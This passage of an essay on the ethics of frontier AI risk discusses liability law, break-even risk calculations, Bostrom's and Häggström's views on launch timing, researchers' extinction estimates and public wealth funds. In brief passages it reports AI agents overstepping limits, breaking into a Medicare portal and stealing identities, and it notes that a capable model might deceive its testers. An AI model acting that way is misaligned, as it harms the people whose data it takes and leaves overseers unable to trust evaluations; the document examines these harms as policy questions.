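A defender might instead compare the developers with the public as a whole, since the world's emissions together may kill millions of people. But a farmer who owns no car emits hardly anything, and other people's driving does not remove her claim against a developer. The developers' employees also drive, fly and spread colds. The ordinary risks they impose on the public roughly offset those the public imposes on them, so the risk from the developers' models is still not offset.

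Most people don't impose risks as large as an AI developer's, but a few may, such as the head of a laboratory that makes viruses more contagious. She and the developer might owe each other nothing for an accident that happened despite reasonable care.

### Racing as an excuse

A developer might admit that the risk is nonreciprocal but plead that competition leaves it no choice. Saeri and colleagues describe the race between developers as a collective-action problem, in which a company that slows down to make its models safer bears the burden while society gets the benefit. In Fletcher's terms, this is a plea of compulsion, like that of the cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman.

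The cab driver was trying to save his life, while a developer that slows down may lose only money and market share. Abbas argues in *Corporations Choose Differently* that businesses choose between tried-and-tested work with low profits and innovation with higher profits. Those that choose innovation know that it will harm some people despite their precautions. Competition makes the safer work less profitable, but a business can still choose it.

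The plea is stronger if the developer fears that a reckless rival will build a dangerous model first and kill everyone. But a company that claims to make the world safer by staying in the race is offering a justification rather than an excuse, and needs to show that the claim is true. Its own work may speed up the race. Weil suggests in *Your AI Breaks It?* that Meta plausibly helped other developers catch up by releasing its Llama 3.1 model, and that this could lead the leading companies to rush out products carelessly.

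Developers' role in creating the emergency also matters. Suppose the cab driver had agreed to drive the gunman away from a robbery before the gunman turned on him. He would be just as terrified, but an injured pedestrian could fairly object to bearing the harm from his decision to help a robber. Frontier developers likewise chose to enter the race, and each puts more pressure on its rivals when it releases a better model.

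Someone who helped create an emergency may still be unable to get out of it safely on their own. They should then do what they can to end it, which for a developer means supporting rules that would also slow its rivals. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition gives developers an incentive to push for weaker regulation instead. A company that does so cannot also excuse itself by claiming that it has no way to stop.

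Developers need a right to take the risk, and even a good excuse would not give them one. A developer would have to rely on an excuse for years of planned work, while the cab driver needed his for a few seconds.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Under Fletcher's theory, if the risk from frontier AI is nonreciprocal and developers have no excuse, they would have to pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Weil reaches a similar conclusion, mostly by considering incentives.

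He argues that under negligence liability, a victim has to identify a well-established precaution that the developer neglected and that would have prevented her injury. Courts would be unlikely to ask whether the developer should have built the model at all. Similarly, when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle. This is a serious gap for AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions are sufficient.

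Negligence law can demand more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver counted as a breach of the duty of care, although many tugs sailed without one. But the tug's owner could have met that duty by fitting a radio and still sent the tug to sea. Weil worries about cases in which the reasonable precaution would be not to carry out the activity at all.

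American law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil's examples include blasting with dynamite, and he thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. Using AI is now common, but only a few companies train the most powerful models, so the activity that creates the danger is still uncommon.

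*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that dynamite does harm within predictable limits, whereas an AI system can behave in ways that surprise even experts. This unpredictability makes the harm harder to insure against, but it hardly weakens the victims' claim. For example, someone who lives next to a quarry would have more reason to complain if nobody knew how far the rocks could fly.

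Weil recognises that no court could make a company pay for human extinction, and that even a smaller disaster could bankrupt the company. He therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. If a model does limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the harm and the risk of catastrophe. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, adds that developers should have to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

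Such damages depend on how often near misses happen. Suppose a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion for one incident. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms of up to $10 trillion, but with ten they could charge for only $100 billion. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, charging for human extinction would take eight million near misses. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if warnings are rare, and says the government might then need to approve models in advance.

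### Lost benefits and hidden risks

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, partly because AI may benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose a model that finds security flaws is worth $10 billion to society, but its developer would earn only $1 billion from it and expects to cause $2 billion of harm despite taking care. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm and would lose money, so it might withhold the model even though society would be $8 billion better off with it.

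Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm. But this assumes that they receive most of the benefits, which Ramakrishnan doubts. A better reply is that whoever gains the other $9 billion could help to pay. If the government contributed $2 billion of taxpayers' money, the developer could compensate the victims and still release the model. Keating's principle of matching burdens to benefits would support this.

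Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside what developers owe their victims as a matter of justice. He thinks preventing harm and providing benefits may matter far more when the risks are enormous. His objection is therefore mainly about total harm and benefit, and it leaves open whether uncompensated victims have a complaint.

He also warns that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of its own training and evaluation runs, and a company that expects a lawsuit has less reason to look. This is a serious problem for Weil, but it also affects negligence liability. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate risks before harm occurs.

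*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions a narrower proposal to make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophic accidents, up to a limit. American law already caps liability for nuclear accidents. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to reduce the risk. A cap also leaves victims to bear any loss above it, unless the government pays the rest.

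### The law in late 2026

Negligence is still the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. If it is, people could sue under product liability law. Most of the lawsuits he lists concern harm to users, such as suicides that families blame on chatbots. One concerns harm to a bystander, alleging that a chatbot encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her.

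California now prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Both California and New York require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. A bill before Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers under rules like those for defective products. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would apply to the case of the innocent user whose agent stole identities. It would make the developer liable if an AI system did something that would be a tort for a human, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

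It is unclear whether the Medicare breach violated any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties. A review also suggested making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from engaging in harmful conduct. A developer that had taken such steps would not commit this offence, even if its agent broke into the portal again.

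## Whether AI development works to each person's advantage

Imposing a risk on people who don't impose it in return can still be fair if they benefit from the practice that creates it, as a child who doesn't drive benefits from traffic. Similarly, someone who has never used an AI model might live longer because other people build such models. But Hansson's individual-advantage condition requires that AI development benefit her on balance, taking into account the risk of a catastrophe.

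### The break-even risk

Suppose a person has *L* good years left. AI development will give her *G* more if it goes well, but with probability *p* it will kill her at once. Her expected number of good years is then (1 − *p*)(*L* + *G*), which is more than *L* whenever

*p* < *G*/(*L* + *G*).

The right-hand side is her break-even risk. A year that is twice as good can count as two years, so *G* includes better health and higher income as well as a longer life.

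Someone with 40 good years left who stands to gain 2 more from AI development breaks even at a 4.8 percent risk of death. Another person with 40 years left who stands to gain 20 breaks even at 33 percent. Someone with only 10 good years left who stands to gain 2 breaks even at 17 percent, because he has less to lose. If the actual risk is 10 percent, the first person loses on average from AI development and the other two gain, even if all three agree about how dangerous it is.

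Whether AI development works to a person's advantage therefore depends on her age and health, and also on her access to the benefits. Someone whom the benefits never reach has a *G* of zero, so any risk leaves her worse off. Hansson's condition has to hold for each exposed person, so it can't be tested with a population average, which would hide her loss.

### Fast, slow or not at all

Suppose fast development carries a 10 percent risk and adds 5 good years if it goes well, while slower development carries a 2 percent risk and adds 4.

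| Person | No AI | Fast development | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 good years left | 70 | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| 40 good years left | 40 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| 5 good years left | 5 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 40 good years left, no access to the benefits | 40 | 36.0 | 39.2 |

*Expected good years, with invented risks and gains.*

For the person with 40 years left and access to the benefits, fast development is slightly better than no AI. A developer could truthfully tell her that it works to her advantage, but only by leaving out slower development, which would give her 2.6 more years. If fast development should be compared with the best feasible alternative, she has a good complaint.

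The child with 70 years left does worse under fast development than with no AI at all, as does anyone with more than 45 good years left. The man with 5 years left does best under fast development, but he would lose only about two months if development went slower. Fast development would burden the child much more than that, so the man can't reasonably insist on it.

The person without access loses under both slower and fast development. To break even, she would need to gain about ten months of good life under slower development, which seems achievable, or almost four and a half years under fast development.

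### Estimates of the risk

Researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that they support opposite conclusions. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). For someone with 40 good years left, AI would have to add about 2 years to justify a 5 percent risk and 93 years to justify a 70 percent risk.

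Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' had. These answers add little evidence about the risk because, as Kauk points out, they probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys.

Several people at the leading AI companies have publicly given high estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 percent, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the risk is at least 10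 percent, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation.

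These figures don't all estimate the same risk. Williams's estimate is for something like the fast path, so it can't be used for the slower one. People who lost control of their future might go on living, in which case the survey's 5 percent overstates the chance of dying.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in 2024, 54 percent said AI had more benefits than risks and only 9 percent said the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). But a researcher who expects large benefits could give the first answer and still put the chance of catastrophe at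 5 percent. Researchers have also seen much more capable models since then, and more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

### Turning benefits into years of life

According to Tech Brew, 75 percent of the researchers in the University College London poll cited better access to education as a potential benefit of AI, 72 percent cited easier jobs and 57 percent cited better access to healthcare.

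Even a medical benefit may add little to anyone's life. If an AI system diagnoses an illness that a doctor would have missed, the diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists and the patient can get it. Someone who lives far from any laboratory may not be able to get the tests that the system orders.

AI could also save scientists time without bringing new treatments much sooner. Patients benefit only after a treatment has passed through every stage of research, and if AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the untested ideas pile up.

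Adding several years to the average life is hard. Road crashes cause a little under 2 percent of the world's deaths. If each victim loses 40 good years, preventing every road death would add about nine months to the average life. To justify a 10 percent risk of death for someone with 40 years left, AI would have to add four years, more than five times as much.

More than a billion people use AI, which leaves about seven billion who don't. Some of them benefit anyway, for example if their doctor uses it. But new treatments usually reach rich countries first, whereas a worldwide catastrophe would reach everyone at once. People in poor countries may therefore bear the full risk for years before they receive much in return.

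### Bostrom's case for speed

Nobody has measured benefits large enough to justify a risk of 10 percent or more, so the case for taking such a risk rests on what AI might do later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes that case for people who are already alive. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, still takes the danger seriously, but he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who doesn't play can expect to stay healthy. He thinks humanity is more like a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will eventually die too.

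His simplest model compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Launching would leave life expectancy unchanged if the risk of dying from the launch were 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that break-even risk would be 33 percent.

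Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. In his basic model, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once that risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, then under the formula, launch comes when the risk is 19 percent. At that point, another year of safety work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5 percent of people would die of ordinary causes during that year. Since some of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, the gain and the loss are roughly equal.

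| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

*Best launch times, calculated from Bostrom's formula with his death rates.*

The recommended wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system to test. He therefore advises moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. Even this case for speed does not support launching every system as soon as it is ready.

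Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier AI launch, since they have less to lose and may not survive a long wait. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice require, that is a reason to launch sooner.

This argument seriously challenges the view that caution always protects the vulnerable, but it works only if they would receive the benefits. Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would gain from a successful launch, and whether Hansson's condition is met depends on the answers. For example, a poor woman of 75 has a reason to want an early launch only if the new medicine would reach her in time.

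### How much depends on 1,400 years

Someone can doubt Bostrom's 1,400 years and still get a high break-even risk. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1 percent chance of leading to such long lives, and otherwise adds 2 years. For someone with 40 years left, the expected gain is nearly 16 years, and her break-even risk is 28 percent.

That calculation treats every extra year as equally valuable. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, so he also tries a version in which later years matter less. With the degree of risk aversion he uses, her break-even risk falls from 28 to 14 percent, and a more cautious person's would be lower still. People can reasonably differ in how averse to risk they are, which makes it harder to show that a risky launch benefits each of them.

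In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Some readers have objected that a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would then be acceptable under his simple model, provided that the others lived for 1,400 years. If nobody knew who would survive, each person's expected years of life would rise from 40 to 56. Hardly anyone would think this made the launch permissible. Raising everyone's expected years of life is therefore not enough to show that a practice is fair, though lowering someone's can show that it is unfair.

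Bostrom advises readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that other important factors are missing. One is the interests of future people. It is debatable whether extinction wrongs people by preventing them from ever being born, but many people alive now care whether humanity has a future, and the break-even model leaves that out too.

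It also leaves out deaths caused by delay. A treatment that arrives ten years late is useless to the people who die in the meantime, and societies have made mistakes of this kind before. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that activists who obstructed nuclear power thought they were saving the world but left it more dependent on fossil fuels.

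Still, if a sick man dies while developers proceed carefully, his illness kills him, whereas a launch meant to save him could kill his granddaughter. He has a claim to the developers' help, but it is doubtful that this claim extends to help that puts her life at risk. This reply is weaker if the launch would also improve her prospects, as it would on Bostrom's assumptions. The disagreement therefore depends on how large the gains would be and how likely people are to get them.

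### Häggström's case against the risk

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI developers are taking far too high a risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-upcoming decision about whether to release GPT-5. A new model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might endanger eight billion people instead of four, and OpenAI does not ask for their consent as the driver asks for the passenger's.

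The taxi comparison understates what people may lose by delaying AI, since the passengers lose almost nothing by waiting for the bridge, while Bostrom's patient may die if he waits. But Häggström's main argument doesn't depend on this comparison. He puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers must show convincingly that it is small before they release a model. He argues that testing can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might deceive its testers.

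Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI. Häggström's rule about the burden of proof resembles Hansson's view that a company must justify exposing Ms Smith to risk, and neither should demand certainty.

Häggström replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, rather than of everyone.

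### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development.

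In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson complained that some readers had confused his Faust parameter with an estimate of the danger. He then estimated a probability of about 2 percent that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, which happened to be similar to his Faust parameter. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured proceeding "with extreme caution".

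Many people who work on national security seem to think the risk from AI has already reached the limit of what they would accept. In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their threshold for continuing to push for American leadership.

The risk one person would accept in exchange for knowledge, which Aaronson calls a Faust parameter, does not determine what risk others must accept. Aaronson might gladly accept a 2 percent risk of catastrophe to learn whether there is a quantum theory of gravity, but a farmer who has never wondered about it gains much less from the answer. If she bears the same risk, a developer has to offer her something she has reason to want.

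### Thirty-five releases

Häggström warns against applying a limit of this kind to one release at a time. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one model, it seems acceptable for the next, and for every rival's models too. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent, so the total risk is just over 50 percent.

For someone with 40 good years left, AI would have to add 41 more to make up for the combined risk of all 35 releases. The total risk would stay at 2 percent only if each release carried a risk of about one in 1,700.

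The risks from different model releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the whole approach to building these models is fatal from the first release, and otherwise every release is safe. The total risk is then 2 percent however many models companies release, and if the first release is safe, so are the rest. But later models are more capable, so safe early releases are limited evidence about later ones. GPT-5 caused no catastrophe, but we should have expected that even if its risk had been 2 percent.

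A limit on risk should apply to the whole course of AI development, across all companies. Otherwise each developer can call its own release an acceptable risk while the total risk grows far beyond what any of them would defend.

### Whether developers could go more slowly

The slower path counts against fast development only if people could take it. Some American officials think they can't. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less scrupulous countries. Better chips could also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ended.

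These are good reasons to doubt that going slower would reduce the risk from 10 to 2 percent. But in the earlier example, slower development is still better than fast development for the person with 40 years left as long as it brings the risk below 8 percent.

It may also be possible to make slowing AI development easier. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers at leading AI companies called for government support for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If these tools do not exist yet, an immediate slowdown may be difficult, but a government that could help create them cannot keep using their absence as an excuse. A slowdown would also suit most Americans, who want AI development slowed but not stopped, according to a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.

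### Separating the useful from the most dangerous

Doctors and scientists get their present benefits from existing models, which they could keep using if companies stopped training more powerful ones. A developer therefore has to justify its next training run by the benefits the new model would add to those people already have.

Beneficial AI development cannot be fully separated from dangerous development. A general-purpose model that becomes better at biology may become more useful to both a hospital and a terrorist. Income from harmless uses also funds riskier research. The largest benefits that Bostrom describes come from superintelligence, so people might lose them if they gave it up.

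But a rule could single out some kinds of work. A central concern of the researchers who called for pacing tools was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors. A government could restrict that without taking a diagnostic system away from any doctor or stopping a chemist from using AI to look for new drugs.

Progress with narrower systems would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, developed without superintelligence, that within five years would slow age-related decline by 90 percent. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then mean about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now. He doubts such treatments will come quickly, because they must go through clinical trials and then take time to reach the whole world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would presumably face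 some of the same delays. A developer that defends its most dangerous work by promising longer lives should therefore explain why less dangerous systems could not provide them.

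## Fair shares of the gains from AI and a say in the decision

AI development could be unfair even if it left everyone better off, after allowing for the risk of a catastrophe. Everyone also gains in Hansson's two-class society, which is still unfair. Under the fair-share condition, people exposed to the risk can object to how the gains are divided, and under the equal-influence condition they can object that they had too little say in the decision.

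### Owners and users

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. At the end of its first day of trading, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). An equal split of that value among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each person about $213. The chipmaker Nvidia had just reported net income of $65.3 billion for one quarter, or roughly $8 per person. It returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

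Nvidia has already earned its money, but Anthropic's market value reflects investors' forecast of what the company will earn. Anthropic is still unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). If investors have greatly overestimated those earnings, Anthropic's owners will gain much less than $1.75 trillion.

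Members of the public can own shares in some of these companies, but only if they have savings. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for people investing their own money, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). The offering covered only a small part of the company, so these shares were at most about 1 percent of Anthropic. Many more people own AI companies through their pensions. Eight technology companies associated with AI, including Nvidia and Microsoft, make up over 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to a Congressional Research Service study described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

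Profits and share prices do not measure what users gain from AI. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to a customer and what she pays for it. If a free chatbot teaches a student as much as a tutor she would have paid $300, she gains $300, even if the company loses money on her.

### Whether cheap products make large profits fair

A defender of the AI companies can argue that users already get most of the gains. Suppose a billion users each gain $500 a year more than they pay. That is $500 billion a year, nearly twice what Nvidia would earn at its current rate.

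The defender can add that users would have no such products if nobody had expected to profit from them. Rawls held that inequalities in wealth can be just if they work to the greatest benefit of those who have least. On that principle, Anthropic's owners may become extremely rich if no other arrangement would do more for the poorest. But the defender has to show this, because if investors would have put up the same money for half the profit, the other half did nothing for the poor.

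A critic can reply that consumer surplus is a return for buying something, not for being put in danger. Someone who would pay $5 for a loaf of bread and gets it for $3 gains $2, and the baker owes her nothing more. But if his oven might also burn down her house, the $2 does not compensate her for that risk, because customers across town get the same $2 without facing it. An AI catastrophe would endanger everyone, but people who never use AI would bear the same risk as its users without getting any of the surplus.

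The critic thinks that bearing the risk should itself earn people a share of the gains. An investor who risks $1,000 on an AI company gets a claim on its profits, but a farmer whose life the company puts at risk gets none. The farmer isn't entitled to as much as the investors and engineers, who also contribute money and work, but her claim suggests that everyone who bears the risk should get something for it, whether or not they are customers.

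Paying people in cash for the risk would be very expensive. If a death again counts as a loss of $10 million, a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 a year to each person. Paying everyone in the world that much would cost $8.2 trillion a year, more than 30 times Nvidia's yearly profit at its current rate. All of Nvidia's profit would cover a yearly risk of only about three in a million. A company could reduce the bill by paying less to people in poor countries, who might accept less for the same risk, but they would accept it because they are poor.

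If the risk is anywhere near AI researchers' estimates, most people's return for bearing it has to come from what AI does for them. The defender is right to count those benefits, and a company's market value is a poor measure of how unfair its gains are. But the critic is right that people who get little or nothing from the products still have a complaint, however much the average user gains. A developer could do more for them by giving rural clinics free use of a diagnostic system than by making its chatbot cheaper for people who already have one.

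### Wealth funds and windfall clauses

Several American politicians and companies have proposed giving the public a share directly. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require the largest American AI companies to transfer half of their equity to a public fund. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would at first pay everyone in the United States $1,000 a year. The fund would also help pay for housing and other public needs, according to *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026).

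OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested a 5 percent stake in each leading company (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). If that covered the same companies as the Sanders bill, it would be worth a tenth as much, or about $100 a year to each American. President Trump has also discussed public stakes with the industry, but no legal mechanism for them existed in June (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

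None of these plans was in force by autumn. In August, the Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

Sanders compares his fund to those of Norway and Alaska, whose money comes from oil. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for such funds. The objection has some merit, since oil is a natural resource and engineers made the models. But the public's claim does not have to rest on owning a resource. If bearing a risk earns a share, people have a claim on AI companies that they do not have on a company that endangers nobody.

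On that basis, the Sanders fund might give Americans a fair share, depending on the risk. By the earlier figures, $1,000 a year would compensate a person for a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000. But people elsewhere would get nothing, although a catastrophe could kill them too. If the fund divided the same money among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year.

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Suppose the threshold is a yearly profit above 1 percent of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion, about four times what Nvidia now earns in a year, so even a company bound by the clause would owe nothing yet. People would bear the risk for years in return for money that might never come. A clause with a lower threshold, or one that required the company to pay for public health programmes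 from the start, would do better.

A public stake can also make it harder to control the risk. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem that the government would be regulating companies from which it profits. If half of the companies' value belonged to the public, a regulator who halted a dangerous training run might also cut every voter's yearly payment. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation.

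### Exposure at another's discretion

Even if a company pays people generously, it may still have had no right to decide for everyone. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained, "They didn’t ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." She could have made the same complaint if Google had paid her.

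In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use the republican theory of freedom, particularly the philosopher Philip Pettit's version, to explain her complaint. On this theory, one person dominates another if he has unchecked power to interfere with her choices, even if he never uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind.

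On their account, a risk imposition is dominating when the exposed person depends on someone who can endanger her at will and with impunity, and she cannot easily get away. The two parties usually also differ in power, as Google and the boy's parents do. But two drunk drivers can dominate each other as equals, so making a risk reciprocal does not necessarily remove the domination.

The account fits frontier AI well. When OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026, everyone who might have been in danger benefited from its caution. But the company alone made that decision, and people who would have preferred a longer pause had no way to insist on one. They also cannot move out of reach of a worldwide catastrophe. In this respect they are like the slave with the kind master, although the developer controls far less of their lives.

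Maheshwari and Nyholm add to Hansson's principle the requirement that the practice exposing someone to a risk must not involve domination. Paying her does not meet this requirement, since she may be just as dependent afterward. She needs some control over the decision, or institutions that check the people who make it.

This complaint differs from the one in Ferretti's *Risk imposition and freedom* (2016). Ferretti measures a person's freedom by the range of actions open to them, and argues that a risk reduces it. On her view, a developer could in principle make up for a risk by making other actions possible. Suppose AI cures a woman's chronic illness, so that she can work and travel for the first time. Her freedom in Ferretti's sense may grow greatly, but her survival still depends on what the developer decides to train next.

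One objection to the domination account is that it condemns too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park slightly endangers other people without asking them, and so does every driver. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that these activities may involve some domination, but their benefits often outweigh it. That reply is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. If the benefits of driving can outweigh the domination it involves, AI developers will say the same of AI.

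A better reply is that drivers do not have unchecked power over each other. They need licences, they must obey speed limits, and the police can stop them. A pedestrian who thinks the limit on her street is too high can ask the council to lower it. Driving would be much more like frontier AI development if each driver set her own speed limit and could raise it whenever another driver overtook her.

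### Passengers and pedestrians

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) combine this account of domination with Hansson's three roles of deciding, benefiting and being exposed. Following the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, they distinguish four ways people can depend on whoever makes the decision.

| Relationship | Who decides | Who benefits | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
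| Paternalist | Robotaxi developer | Passenger | Passenger |
| Guarantor | Microsoft, which promises to pay users' legal costs in copyright cases | Users of its AI tools | Microsoft |
| Negative externality | Developer of an AI system that designs surgical tools | The same developer | Worker who makes the tools on a 3D printer |
| Adjudicatory | Regulator | AI company | The public |

*The four relationships, with examples based on those given by Douglas and colleagues.*

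A person can depend on someone without being dominated by them. A robotaxi's passengers depend on its developer, but they chose to get in, and the developer has to answer to them. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose the robotaxi, and they can keep it off their roads only by campaigning for a law against it. The developer decides, within the limits of traffic law, how much danger to put them in. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the developer dominates pedestrians and other drivers but not its passengers.

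They do not discuss frontier models, but the distinction applies to them too. Someone who pays for a chatbot is like a passenger with respect to its ordinary faults, because she can cancel her subscription if it gives bad advice. But she is like a pedestrian with respect to a catastrophe, because cancelling would not make her any safer.

The table also shows the problem with giving the government a half share of the AI industry. A government that decides which AI systems are safe enough is meant to be an adjudicator, with nothing to gain from either answer. Once it owns half of the industry, it both decides and benefits, like the developer in the third row.

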